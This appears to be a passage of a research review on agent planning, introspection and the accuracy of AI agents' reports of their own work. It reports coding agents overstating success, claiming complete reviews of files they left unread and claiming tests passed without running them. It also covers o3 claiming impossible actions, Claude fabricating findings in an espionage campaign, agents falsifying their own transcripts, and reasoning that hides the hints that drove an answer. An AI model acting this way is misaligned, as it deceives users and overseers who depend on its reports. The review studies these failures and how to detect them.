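Over 3,194 decisions, the average gap fell from 0.467 before reasoning to 0.268 after it. The probe's accuracy in identifying the agent's exact square also fell, from 35% to 13%, compared with under 3% for guessing. So after reasoning, the agent's moves fit its apparent beliefs better, but those beliefs were harder to decode. However, the gap is only as reliable as the values used to calculate it. On states not used for fitting, the value model predicted only 29% of the agent's moves before reasoning and 45% after, compared with 25% for guessing.

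In three cases in the paper, the agent walked into a wall, but when the researchers asked the model about the same grid in a separate run, it correctly said that the way was blocked. Three cases are too few to show how often this happens, and the model may have worked out the answer only because someone asked. Still, the cases show that a correct answer about the environment doesn't guarantee that the agent uses that knowledge when it acts.

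Okcu and colleagues did intervene, and the results depended on what they changed. When they gave the model reasoning from a different decision, it assigned a probability of 60% to 67% to the move that reasoning had led to, and only 13% to 17% to its own original move. Adding a single sentence saying that its second choice was correct usually changed the model's choice, though less often when it was already confident.

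Changing the activations did much less. The researchers chose a stretch of up to 12 tokens near the end of the reasoning, where a probe could estimate how settled the decision was. Pushing the activations towards a particular move produced that move 3.6% of the time, no better than a random push of the same size. Replacing all the activations in the stretch with those from another decision worked in 21% of cases. The rest of the written reasoning remained in the context, which may be why these edits had little effect.

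Much of what guides this kind of agent's next move may therefore be in the text it has written, so its activations at any one moment may not contain a complete plan. The model's moves clearly depended on what its reasoning said, which qualifies the sceptical lesson from the maze experiments, where models did well after training on working that belonged to other mazes. But an agent can follow a sentence naming the correct move without necessarily working out consequences. A more revealing edit would change a fact, such as which door is locked, and leave the agent to work out what to do.

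### Many narrow rules

Researchers have also found that models can get right answers by combining many narrow rules. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin and colleagues looked for a general method of arithmetic in several language models and instead found what they called a bag of heuristics. Individual neurons, the small units of the network, responded to simple patterns, such as one of the numbers lying in a certain range, and raised the scores of answers that fit the pattern. Together the neurons usually favoured the right answer, although none of them did the sum alone.

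The study of Claude 3.5 Haiku found something similar when the model added 36 and 59. The model estimated that the sum was near 92 and separately computed that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 must end in 5. Combining these results gave 95, but when asked how it got the answer, the model described the method taught in schools.

Haiku can reuse a narrow addition rule well outside ordinary sums. The feature for adding a 6 and a 9 was also active when Haiku predicted the year in a reference to volume 36 of a journal. The journal was founded in 1960, so the year of volume 36 was 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for adding two 9s, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. A sceptic can fairly say that the model still has no general method of addition.

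These results don't count directly against planning, because a world model could consist of many small rules about what each control does. But the rules have to fit together. If they don't, the agent will predict most single steps correctly and go wrong when it has to combine them.

Keyon Vafa and colleagues tested this in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024). They trained models on directions for taxi journeys in New York. The models almost always gave legal turns, but their answers didn't fit a consistent street map. Two routes that end at the same junction should allow the same onward journeys, yet the models often treated them differently. When the researchers reconstructed the map implied by the models' answers, it contained streets that couldn't exist. Models trained on efficient routes also did much worse when the researchers forced them to take detours.

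In the warehouse, the same test would compare two series of presses that leave the lift and gates in the same positions. An agent with a coherent world model should expect the same results from any further presses after either series.

Vafa and other colleagues reached a similar conclusion about physics in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025). Their model learned to predict the paths of planets very accurately. But when they trained it further to predict the forces on the planets, its predictions didn't match Newton's law of gravity. The law they seemed to follow was wrong and varied with the sample of solar systems.

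One reply is that the result depends on the training data. In the taxi study, a model trained on random journeys handled detours far better than models trained on efficient ones, presumably because its journeys covered more of the streets. An agent can also look again when a prediction fails, which these models couldn't do. And a planner's map only has to be good enough for the choices it faces.

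Interventions also support the claim that some networks have internal models. Ma and Rui cite work on a network trained on moves from the board game Othello, which developed a representation of the board. When researchers altered that representation, the network's output changed. Nainani and colleagues cite a chess program whose activations contained good moves up to three turns ahead. The Sokoban agent is another example, as it formed plans that researchers could alter.

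But all of these networks, and Vafa's, learned one set of rules over a long period of training. An agent in an unfamiliar system has to build a world model during a single run, from the results it gets in that run. A network could do one well and the other badly, and none of the experiments above tests the second on its own. Even the grid studies put the whole grid in the prompt. Arghal and colleagues did this partly because language models, including the strongest they tried, performed badly when they could see only part of the grid.

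### Small models and short tasks

The models in these experiments are also much weaker than the agents people argue about, and the tasks are much shorter. A couplet takes a few words and a walk across a grid takes perhaps twenty moves, whereas an investigation of a computer network can take hours. None of these experiments examines the activations of a frontier model during such an investigation.

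Part of the reason is that companies keep the weights of most leading models private. Finding features is also expensive because it usually requires training a further set of networks for every model, and Hanna and Ameisen say that few such networks exist for large open models. Their method works best when a single token reveals the plan, as "an" does before "accountant", but no single token does so in a long investigation. They suggest starting instead from a broader action, such as a refusal or a particular suggestion, and tracing what caused it, but few researchers have tried this.

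We can't safely guess what larger models do from the trend among small ones. In the Qwen3 models, planning improved with size. But Llama-3.1-70B didn't use the rhyme at the line break and the much smaller Gemma-3-27B did, so size isn't the only thing that matters.

Training may matter more. During ordinary training on text, a model that fails to prepare for a word still gets the correct earlier words from the text, so training penalizes it little. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that models are under more pressure to plan when they have to continue from their own poor choices, as in some kinds of reinforcement learning. Developers train many agents that way, so results from the small models may understate what those agents can do. But an agent that can write its plan down has less need to hold it in its activations.

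Outsiders could start to close the gap with open-weight models. One candidate is GLM-5.2, which the UK AI Security Institute ran on its 32-step network. Anyone with enough computing power can inspect and alter its activations. A researcher could pause the model partway through a long task, change its representation of something it found earlier, and see whether it takes a different route to the same goal.

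## Whether an agent's report matches the record of its actions

Anyone who has an agent's log can check the agent's report against it, while few people can inspect a frontier model's activations. Checking the report can't show whether the agent planned, but it matters because most people learn about an agent's work from its report.

### Support and completeness

Support and completeness measure how well a report matches the log. Support is the share of the report's claims that can be confirmed from the log. Completeness is the share of the important actions in the log that appear in the report.

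Suppose an agent in the warehouse takes eight important actions:

1. It opens gate 1.
2. It calls the lift, which stays still.
3. It closes gate 1.
4. It calls the lift, which moves.
5. It opens gate 2.
6. It calls the lift, which moves.
7. It presses the control for gate 3, but the gate stays shut.
8. It resets the simulation and presses that control again, with the same result.

The agent then makes six claims. It says that it opened gate 1, that the lift stayed still when called, that it opened gate 2, and that the lift then moved. It also says it tested the interlock on gate 3 and repeated the test on gate 2 to be sure. The log supports four of the six claims, so support is 67%. Those four claims cover four of the eight actions (1, 2, 5 and 6), so completeness is 50%.

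An agent can easily raise either number if it lets the other fall. It gets perfect support by making a single true claim, and perfect completeness by listing everything it could possibly have done. Neither number measures how much an error matters. Leaving out that the agent closed gate 1 does little harm, but the owner of the warehouse will now believe that someone has tested gate 3, which the agent couldn't open.

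### One action in eleven

In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) compared agents' reports with logs of their actions. They used SWE-chat, a public collection of 5,851 sessions in which developers worked with coding agents. The agents took 355,942 actions, such as reading a file, changing it or running a command. The report is the agent's last message in the session.

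A language model split each report into claims. Fixed rules, or a model where the rules couldn't decide, then matched each claim to at most one action. From these matches, the researchers calculated

omission = 1 − (actions that some claim refers to) / (all actions in the log)

Omission is the share of an agent's actions that its report leaves out. Unlike completeness, it counts every action, important or not. It averaged 0.906 in the 5,115 sessions where it could be measured, so the reports referred on average to 9.4% of the actions, or about one in eleven.

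The researchers also tested how well a model could reconstruct the log from the report alone. They asked it to list the actions that the report implied, sorted into six types such as reading, writing and running commands. They scored the list against the log using F1, which is high only if the list contains few wrong items and leaves out few right ones. The average was 0.202 out of a possible 1, so the lists matched the logs poorly.

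The scores are low partly because the reports are so much shorter than the logs. The median log had 59 actions and the median report had four claims. Each claim can match only one action, so four correct claims would cover at most 7% of a 59-action log, for an F1 of at most 2 × 4 / (4 + 59), or 0.13. The median score in the study was 0.143.

The results therefore mostly show that reports are short and that people want short reports. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich reply that it matters how much shorter they are and what they leave out. But their measure gives every action the same weight, so it can't show whether the missing actions were important. An agent that reads 40 files and changes one can reasonably mention only the change. But if it runs a test five times and the test passes only once, it should mention the four failures. To measure completeness, someone would have to decide which actions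 were important.

Omissions from an agent's report also did little to predict whether the developer would later change or remove its code. The omission rate was only about 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where that happened.

### Reports that drift towards the plan

The researchers also wanted to know whether agents describe what they did as if it had followed their plans, as Suchman believes people do. They turned each session's plan (P), log (L) and report (R) into sequences of the six action types. To compare two sequences, they found the longest series of items that appears in both in the same order, with gaps allowed. If LCS is the length of that series and |P| is the number of steps in the plan, then

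divergence = 1 − LCS(P, L) / |P|

repair = LCS(R, P) / |R| − LCS(R, L) / |R|

Divergence measures how far the agent departed from its plan. Repair is positive if the report matches the plan better than it matches the log of the agent's actions.

Suppose an agent plans to read a file, change it and run a test. It reads the file and changes it twice, but stops without running the test. It then reports that it did all three steps. Two of the three planned steps are in the log, so divergence is 1 − 2/3, or 0.33. All three reported steps are in the plan but only two are in the log, so repair is 3/3 − 2/3, which is also 0.33.

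In the 2,327 sessions that had all three records, the median repair was exactly zero, and 38.7% of sessions had positive repair. So the reports generally didn't resemble the plans more than the logs. But repair rose with divergence (the correlation was 0.55), and this hardly changed when the researchers controlled for the lengths of the three sequences. They conclude that when agents abandon their plans, their reports drift back towards those plans.

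But part of this relationship follows from the formulas. Repair can be positive only if the agent departed from its plan, because a log that contains the whole plan in order also contains any series that the report shares with the plan. We would therefore expect repair to rise somewhat with divergence even if agents ignored their plans when writing their reports. The drift may be real, but a correlation of 0.55 isn't a good measure of it. To find out how much of the rise comes from the formulas, researchers could replace each report with one of similar length from another session and see how strongly repair still rises with divergence.

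The six action types are also coarse. If an agent says it ran the tests but the log records a different command at that point, the report still counts as a match.

### Plans that agents declare and don't carry out

Agents often depart from their plans. In the SWE-chat sessions, they abandoned an average of 28% of the steps in their stated plans. But how far an agent departed from its plan didn't predict whether the developer would later change the agent's code.

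Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) studied such departures in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* Three open-weight models each wrote a plan for a task and then worked as ordinary agents with the plan in their context. A program checked whether the agent carried out, in the declared order, all the steps that the program could score. The agent could take extra actions between those steps and still pass.

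Depending on the model, agents kept to their plans in 22% to 27% of runs in a simulated household, 28% to 45% of runs on websites, and 12% to 25% of runs repairing software. The figures for a second set of web tasks are mostly higher, but those in the paper's text don't match those in its table.

In the simulated household, the three models kept an average of 41% of their plans when the plans had four or five steps, but only 12% when they had six or seven. Some decline is expected, because an agent that carries out each step 82% of the time will complete a five-step plan 37% of the time and a seven-step plan 25% of the time. The models' decline was steeper than this. The longer plans may also have been for harder tasks.

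These percentages are rough because it is often unclear whether an agent followed its plan. When two people judged 100 of the runs, the program's judgments matched theirs only weakly (κ of 0.31 and 0.34, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). But the two people agreed with each other hardly any more (0.35).

An agent that drops its plan may still be planning. If it finds that gate 3 won't open, it should give up any step that depends on opening it. The small effect of the written plans is more informative. In the household tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Flash succeeded in 44% of runs without a written plan and 48% with one. It succeeded in 84% when the harness broke the plan into subgoals and assigned each one to a separate worker. The model could produce useful plans but benefited little from them until other software enforced them. So part of the credit for the planning belongs to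 the harness, as it did with the search program FLARE.

Oota and colleagues also had a language model rate the plans in the household tasks. The ratings had almost no relation to whether the agent succeeded, so an impressive plan at the start of a log is weak evidence of what follows. The reasoning just before an action is probably a better guide, since Okcu's group found that replacing it usually changed an agent's next action.

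### How many claims are false

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also calculated the share of claims that the log didn't support, which was 35.3%. They draw no conclusion from it because the model that judged the claims turned out to be unreliable. When they coded 99 claims by hand without looking at the model's verdicts, the two sets of judgments agreed on 56% of the claims, for a κ of only 0.185.

The judge accepted 37 claims that were rejected in hand coding, and rejected only 7 that were accepted. In one session, the agent reported that all tests had passed, but the log contained only searches through the test files. Because most of the disagreements favoured the agent, the true share of unsupported claims is probably above 35.3%. The 99 claims can't be used to estimate how far above, because the researchers drew them from each of the judge's verdict categories rather than at random from all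 claims.

A better estimate comes from hand-checked reports in the same collection. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, took 435 reports from separate sessions. One author compared each report with the record of the work and another verified the result. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 reports, or 37%. (They call such claims "unfaithful", but the claims are mostly about actions and results, so "inaccurate" is the better word here.)

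The 37% and 35.3% figures are similar by coincidence, because one is a share of reports and the other a share of claims. Yang's group doesn't directly give the share of claims that were supported. But the error rates it reports for an automatic checker imply that about 480 of the 2,356 claims used to test the checker were false or unsupported, which would mean about 80% were supported. The bad claims are concentrated in a minority of reports, since 273 reports had none and 57 had three or more.

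To find out what kinds of mistakes agents make, the group studied 339 other claims, which agents had withdrawn after a developer challenged them. In 69% of these, the agent had overstated its success. One agent merged some changes, ran 225 tests that all passed, sent the result to the wrong place and reported "Done". A list of those actions would have been accurate, but the claim that the task was done was wrong.

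Another 12% were faulty technical explanations, such as when the agent named a cause without ruling out others. An agent reporting a weakness could easily make the same mistake. If the lift moves while gate 2 is open, the log supports the claim that the interlock failed, but blaming a worn sensor would require more evidence.

A model can sometimes check reports in place of a person. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra each report, the record of the work and guidance based on the common errors. It caught 87% of the bad claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were bad. When they only asked Astra to find such claims, it caught 60%. But the same group wrote the guidance and the rules for the hand labels, which may have raised the agreement between Astra and the labels. The judge in the other study failed, so anyone who uses a model this way should first test it against hand labels.

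Developers' complaints are another source of evidence. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) searched 20,574 sessions for moments when a developer corrected an agent or objected to its work. They found 16,118 such moments, and the agent had misreported its own work in 22.6% of them. Between February 2025 and April 2026, complaints became less frequent overall, but misreporting made up a growing share of them.

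This could mean that agents' code is improving faster than their honesty about it. However, the growth wasn't statistically significant within either code-editor or command-line sessions alone. Misreporting made up a larger share of complaints in command-line sessions, which became more common over the period, so the shift toward them may explain part of the growth. Developers also complain only about errors they notice, so the study can't show how often misreporting goes undetected.

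*AgentSWE* (2026), which asks agents to build and improve other agents, found nine final reports that contradicted the record, all of which claimed completion. None of the 21 reports in which the agent admitted failure or partial completion contradicted the record. The numbers are small, but they suggest that an agent's admission of failure is more reliable than its claim of success.

### Claiming to have read everything

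Reviewing files for faults is more like finding weaknesses in an unfamiliar system than writing code is. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave twelve recent models five review tasks, including a security audit and a check of mathematical proofs. They asked each agent how it had decided what to cover. All the files together fit within every model's context, so no agent had to skip any for lack of room.

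The researchers counted a file as read if even one line found only in that file reached the agent. By this generous standard, agents still left at least one file unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs the report was misleading, because the agent either claimed a complete review or didn't mention the gap. These are the results for six of the models:

| Model | Runs with a file unread | Of those, claimed a complete review | Of those, didn't mention the gap |
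|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61% | 59% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53% | 74% | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59% | 58% | 37% |
| Grok 4.6 | 82% | 10% | 66% |
| GLM-5.3 | 60% | 52% | 13% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 57% | 74% | 9% |

Leaving a file unread can be sensible if the agent has worked out that the file doesn't matter. To see whether these gaps mattered, the researchers planted defects in the files. Agents that read something from every file missed 32% of the defects, while agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58%. Agents that admitted a gap missed more (77%), but anyone reading their reports would know the review was unfinished.

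When the researchers required six of the models to use subagents (further agents that each take part of a task), more runs covered every file. But among the runs that didn't, 83% to 100% of the reports were misleading, depending on the model. A main agent that relies on its subagents' summaries can also repeat their mistakes.

The rates probably overstate the problem for ordinary tasks. Smyth and colleagues made the file collections large and complicated because simpler ones didn't reliably produce overclaiming. They also developed the tasks mostly by trying them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against that model.

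They suggest, but didn't test, that training rewards agents for appearing to finish, since a grader who reads only the report can't tell whether the agent did the work. The sceptics' idea that agents write reports from templates predicts the same errors, since published reviews usually describe finished work. Asking agents for a kind of report that normally lists what the writer didn't check might distinguish between the two explanations. An agent that follows a template should admit its gaps there, while one that learned to look finished might still hide them.

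### Reports of discoveries

An agent that exaggerates may also report weaknesses that don't exist. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how attackers used Claude in an operation that the company attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Claude frequently overstated what it had found and occasionally made up data. It claimed to have login details that didn't work, and some of its "critical discoveries" were already public, so the attackers had to check every result it claimed.

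Anthropic doesn't say how often this happened, and the models have changed since. The case still shows why a report alone isn't enough to establish even that a weakness is real. Someone has to try the login details or reproduce the flaw, as OpenAI's agent did with its suspected flaws in the Linux kernel.

In April 2025, the research organisation Transluce reported that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 had also claimed to have taken actions that were impossible for it. According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI blamed graders that had rewarded attempts for looking successful. It then trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. The three GPT-5.6 models in the file-review tests came out after that change, and 93.6% of their reports on incomplete reviews were still misleading. OpenAI's training may have reduced false claims about impossible tasks, but it didn't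 stop models from overstating work they could have done.

### Keeping the record out of reach

All these comparisons assume that the log is correct. If an agent can change its own log, a false report can score perfectly on support and completeness. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), on the Hugging Face break-in, found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, though only on a small scale.

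The agent must therefore be unable to edit the record. A separate system should write it, and investigators should compare it with the state of the environment wherever they can. In the warehouse, the simulation could record every press and every movement of the lift. If the agent falsely claimed to have tested gate 3, the record would show that the gate never opened.

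## What an accurate report shows about the process behind it

If the agent's report matches a tamper-proof record of its presses on every point, the warehouse owner can rely on the report. But a correct list of presses is very weak evidence that the agent planned them, because the agent could have produced the list by reading its own log.

### What the agent can read

The agent's earlier presses are usually still in its context when it writes its report. Anyone who read the log could write the same report, including a model that had never used the panel. If agents that plan write an accurate report 90% of the time and agents that follow habits do so 88% of the time, an accurate report multiplies the odds that the agent plans by 0.90/0.88, about 1.02.

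An agent's reasons are harder to read from a log than its actions. The agent might report that it opened gate 2 to test a prediction that the lift would stay still. The log can show that it wrote down this prediction before opening the gate, but not that the prediction led it to do so. To report the cause reliably, the agent needs some access to how it made the choice. Accurate accounts of reasons would therefore be stronger evidence of planning than accurate accounts of actions, unless the reason is just a habit, such as always trying the gates in order.

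Lindsey (2026) makes a similar distinction when he defines introspection in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. A model's description of its internal state must be accurate, and it must depend on that state, so that a different state would lead to a different description. The state must also influence the description inside the model, not through its earlier output. A model that infers from its strange earlier replies that someone has talked it out of its safety training does not meet this requirement. Finally, the model must register the state internally before it puts it into words. An agent that works out its reasons by rereading its log does not meet the requirement that the influence be internal, even if it gets the reasons right.

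### A correct sum with the wrong explanation

Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 by combining a rough estimate with an exact last digit, but its explanation described adding the digits in columns and carrying the one. That is a correct way to add the numbers, so the researchers could tell that the model hadn't used it only by looking inside the model.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests how this could happen. Claude may have learned to explain sums by imitating explanations that people wrote, but it had to learn to do sums "in its head" without that guidance. If so, the two skills developed separately, and the explanation doesn't draw on the calculation.

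An agent could likewise justify opening gate 2 by stating what a working interlock should do, whether or not it had predicted anything. People who write about inspections usually give this kind of justification.

Claude's explanations are sometimes right. When it worked out the square root of 0.64, the researchers found features for the intermediate step it described, the square root of 64. But when it had to find the cosine of a large number, it sometimes claimed to have done a calculation that they found no trace of. If they gave it a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards, choosing steps that would lead to that answer. The missing trace is less conclusive than the square root result, because their method captures only a fraction of the model's computation. Still, someone who had only the text would have trouble telling honest working from invented.

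In the addition case, Claude used a method that worked but described a different one. So an agent's false explanation of its actions doesn't show that they came from habit alone.

### People who plan and still misreport

People also misreport their reasons. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) cites a 1977 paper by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, which found that people often confabulate, or make up explanations of their own behaviour without meaning to deceive. It also cites later research suggesting that people who seem to be inspecting their memories to judge how well they have learned something may be relying on a shallow cue, such as how familiar it feels.

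If people can plan and still be wrong about why they acted, an agent's false reasons don't show that it didn't plan. But they aren't much evidence that it did, since an agent that acts only from habit can also give false reasons without realising it. We believe that people plan mainly because we see them take another road when the usual one closes, or buy paint before they need it, rather than because they tell us so.

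A plausible reason is weaker evidence of planning when it comes from a language model than when it comes from a person. A person who gives a false reason on one occasion has usually planned on others and can draw on that experience. A model is trained on an enormous number of explanations by people who planned, so it could learn to produce similar explanations without ever planning.

Even when people explain their own behaviour correctly, they may not be doing it by looking inward. Singh and colleagues mention the philosopher Peter Carruthers, who argues that we learn about our own minds by the same kind of inference we use on other people. If he is right, a friend who had watched us closely might explain our behaviour as well as we can. We could therefore test a model by checking whether it knows anything about itself that a well-informed outsider doesn't.

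### Reasons missing from the written reasoning

A model's explanation can omit part of the prompt that affected its answer. In a hint test, researchers ask a model a question with and without a hint that favours one answer. If the hint changes the answer, they check whether the model's written reasoning mentions the hint. In 2025, Chen and colleagues reported that models could use a hint without mentioning it in their reasoning.

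The test needs repeated runs. Suppose a model chooses option C in 10 of 100 runs without the hint and in 60 of 100 with it. The hint then accounts for about 50 of the 60. If only 20 of the 60 mention the hint, the model must have left it out in at least 30 of the runs where it changed the choice. Nobody could identify those 30 by reading the logs one at a time, because a log records what information the model had but not which parts affected its choice.

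Someone could label gate 2 in the warehouse "recently repaired". If the agent starts with gate 2 far more often when the label is there, but explains its choice by the layout of the panel, its explanation leaves out a cause.

Models that write long reasoning before they answer seem to be more faithful. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a comparison in which three such models were substantially more faithful than models without this kind of reasoning, though the comparison used only one kind of hint and one set of exam questions. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) also found that such models were more faithful, but not completely so.

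The model may also settle on an action well before it states one in its reasoning. Okcu and colleagues stopped a small agent at many points while it reasoned about its next move in a grid, and made it choose immediately. In 752 of 753 decisions, the agent's choice stopped changing before it committed to a move in its written reasoning, typically 523 tokens before. The reasoning after the choice settled can't have changed which move the agent preferred, although a reader might think it decided the move. The earlier reasoning probably did matter, since the preferred move changed six times on average before it settled.

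### Predicting one's own behaviour

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, tested whether a model can predict its own replies better than another model trained to predict them. They trained Llama 70B further on questions about its own replies, such as what the second character of its reply to a certain prompt would be. They also trained GPT-4o, a more capable model, on the same number and mix of examples about Llama. Both models then predicted Llama's replies in new kinds of task, without writing out their reasoning first.

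Llama predicted its own behavior correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o predicted its own behavior correctly 49.4% of the time, while Llama predicted GPT-4o's correctly 36.6% of the time. GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35% as the researchers added more examples, so a shortage of examples doesn't seem to explain Llama's advantage.

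The researchers also changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on another model's replies, which included no questions about GPT-4o itself. Its predictions then matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time. A model that had only memorised facts about itself should have kept predicting the old behaviour.

These models are now old, and the result had limits even when they were new. The models couldn't predict features of longer replies, such as the main character's name in a story they would write. Llama also had no advantage over GPT-4o in predicting whether Llama would change its answer when a user questioned it. Llama was right 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o was right 76.5% of the time.

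Binder and colleagues suggest that a model predicts its own reply by working it out internally and then extracting the feature it needs. This would explain the failures on long replies, which are too long to work out before the model starts writing. It would also mean that the process gives the model information about what it would do but not why, much as someone can find out which foot they put forward first by imagining a flight of stairs.

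Song, Hu and Mahowald object in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) that one model may predict itself better than another because the two differ in their training data or in what they learn easily. Testing each pair in both directions shows that the advantage doesn't come from one model being more capable, but each model might still be better suited to predicting replies like its own. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reports that more recent leading models do have privileged access to how they tend to choose, although success on one task doesn't necessarily carry over to others.

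Singh and colleagues show how easily knowledge available to an outsider can be mistaken for self-knowledge. In an earlier experiment, Llama models had learned to predict labels that researchers calculated from the models' own activations. Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the input text alone, and these predicted the labels at least as well as the Llama models did, so the Llama models could also have relied on the input text.

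### Detecting a planted concept

Lindsey's experiments, first published in October 2025, avoid this problem by changing the model's activations and leaving its input alone. He recorded the activations for a word such as "dust" and subtracted the average for other words to get a pattern for that concept. He then added the pattern to the model's activations while asking whether it detected an "injected thought". A trial counted as a success only if the model said yes, named the right concept, and reported the injection before it mentioned the word. If the word came first, the model might have inferred the injection from its own reply.

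Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time with the best settings. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the standard Claude models reported one. Lindsey also checked that the injections didn't make Opus 4.1 answer yes to unrelated questions. He warns that the ability is unreliable and that the models may have made up the rest of their descriptions, such as how an injected thought felt.

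Another of his experiments is closer to an agent explaining its actions. He inserted the word "bread" into a model's reply where it made no sense, then asked the model about it. The model said the word was an accident. When he also planted the concept of bread in the model's activations before that word, the model accepted the word as intentional. Its answer therefore depended on its earlier activations as well as on the text. A similar test in the warehouse could add a press the agent never chose to its log, then ask whether the agent had meant to make it. But the agent could disown the press just by checking whether it fitted what the agent had been about to do, without knowing why it had been about to do that.

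Singh and colleagues think that even the detection result shows less than it seems to, because a model might detect something unusual without detecting that its activations have been changed. To test this, they added trials in which they used the prompt to tell the model it was obsessed with some concept and left its activations unchanged. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, which had roughly reproduced Claude's results on the original test, often reported these prompts as injected thoughts. When the researchers asked them to choose between a change to the prompt, a change to the activations and no change, neither model could reliably distinguish the two kinds of change. The researchers couldn't run their version on the Claude models Lindsey used, which might do better.

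They also argue that a model introspects in the strong sense only if it has representations about its own representations, as well as access to its internal states. Access alone isn't enough, because a language model uses its activations for every task, including judging whether a film review is positive, and nobody calls that introspection. A simple rule that reported tampering whenever the activations became unusually large could also detect injections. An agent could give useful reports of its reasons without meeting this demanding standard.

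Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, measured how easy the information is to find. They altered a model's activations at one of nine sentences and asked it which sentence they had altered. They also trained a probe to find the altered sentence from the activations:

| Stage of training | Probe | Model's own answer |
|---|---|---|
| After 8.4 billion tokens | 98.3% | 11.1% |
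| Released base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

Even on a network with random weights, the probe was right 37.2% of the time, compared with 11.1% for guessing. The alteration leaves a mark that a very simple program can find, so a model that reports it may have little access to anything else. But the first row shows that a model can contain information it can't yet report. An agent might likewise have a reason that it can't put into words.

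Other follow-ups have mixed results. Rubin and colleagues cite experiments in which injections made models more likely to answer yes, and others in which models detected an injection but could not identify its content. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) repeats Lindsey's test with injections in half the trials. Rubin and colleagues cite it for the finding that success depends on the layer and on how the researchers intervene.

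Reporting a planted concept is also very different from explaining an action. The researchers made the planted concept strong enough for the model to detect, whereas whatever leads an agent to open gate 2 arises during its ordinary work, mixed with everything else the model is computing.

### Whether the report and the choice share a cause

A model can name its real reasons by luck. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) therefore ask whether a report is grounded as well as faithful. A grounded report comes from the process it describes, so it would have been different if that process had been different.

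The researchers trained Qwen3 models to choose on behalf of invented customers. For one customer, a model had to choose between washing machines that differed in noise, price and three other features. The researchers gave each customer random preferences, such as a strong liking for noise, so that the models couldn't guess them from common sense. They trained the models only on the choices and never told them the preferences. Then, in a separate conversation, they asked each model how much weight it gave each feature.

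The largest model learned to report its preferences fairly accurately without being trained to do so, but only after it had learned to choose largely as intended. After 1,000 training steps, the preferences shown by its choices correlated at 0.82 with the intended ones, but its reported preferences correlated at only 0.25 with those shown by its choices. After 3,000 steps, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83.

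To see what had changed, the researchers made 32 pairs of small add-ons to the model. In each pair, both add-ons made good choices for the same new customer, but only one led to faithful reports. The researchers estimated how much each part of an add-on mattered for choosing and for reporting, then compared the two lists of scores. If d and r are the scores for choosing and reporting, their similarity is

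Σ(d × r) / (√Σd² × √Σr²)

Suppose an add-on has three parts, with scores of 3, 4 and 0 for choosing and 3, 0 and 4 for reporting. Only the first part matters for both tasks, and the similarity is 9/(5 × 5), or 0.36. If the tasks shared no parts, the similarity would be 0.

The average similarity was 0.34 for the faithful add-ons and 0.08 for the unfaithful ones. In the unfaithful group, the layer that mattered most for the choice also came 11 layers after the one that mattered most for the report. The researchers think that if a preference is stored too late in the network, the part of the network that puts it into words may not be able to access it. They tested this on a smaller model, which couldn't report its preferences when they trained all 40 of its layers but did much better when they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20.

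This is the most direct evidence so far that a model's report of its reasons can come from the same source as its choices. But the scores of the two groups overlap, so the method can't show whether a particular report is grounded. The researchers note that a faithful add-on with a low score may be a "correct confabulator", which gives the right reasons without drawing on them. Weighing five features of a washing machine also involves no planning, since the model doesn't have to work out what its choice would lead to. To learn whether a model's reports of its plans can be grounded in the same way, someone would have to repeat the experiment with a task that requires looking ahead.

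### Asking the agent for a forecast

A simpler test doesn't require access to the model's activations. A tester stops the warehouse agent partway through its task and makes two copies of the run. The tester asks one copy what it would press next if it pressed the control for gate 2 and the gate stayed shut. In the other copy, the tester disables that control and lets the agent continue until it meets the problem. An agent that has just written a forecast might follow it simply because the forecast is in its context, so the forecast and the action must come from separate copies.

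A language model's choices vary between runs, so the experimenter should run the second copy perhaps 20 times and take the most common next press as the right answer. The question should cover only the next press or two, because the models Binder tested predicted their longer replies badly.

Then give a different model the same log and the same question. A fresh copy of the agent's own model wouldn't be a useful comparison. If the log contains everything in the agent's context, the copy is in exactly the agent's position. The other model should be at least as capable and should have studied the agent's choices in earlier runs, as GPT-4o had studied Llama's. Suppose the experimenter does this for 40 different failures and gets these results:

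| | Other model right | Other model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent right about itself** | 14 | 14 |
| **Agent wrong about itself** | 4 | 8 |

In the 14 cases where both are right, the agent's behaviour was predictable from the log or from common sense, so these cases aren't evidence that the agent knows anything special about itself.

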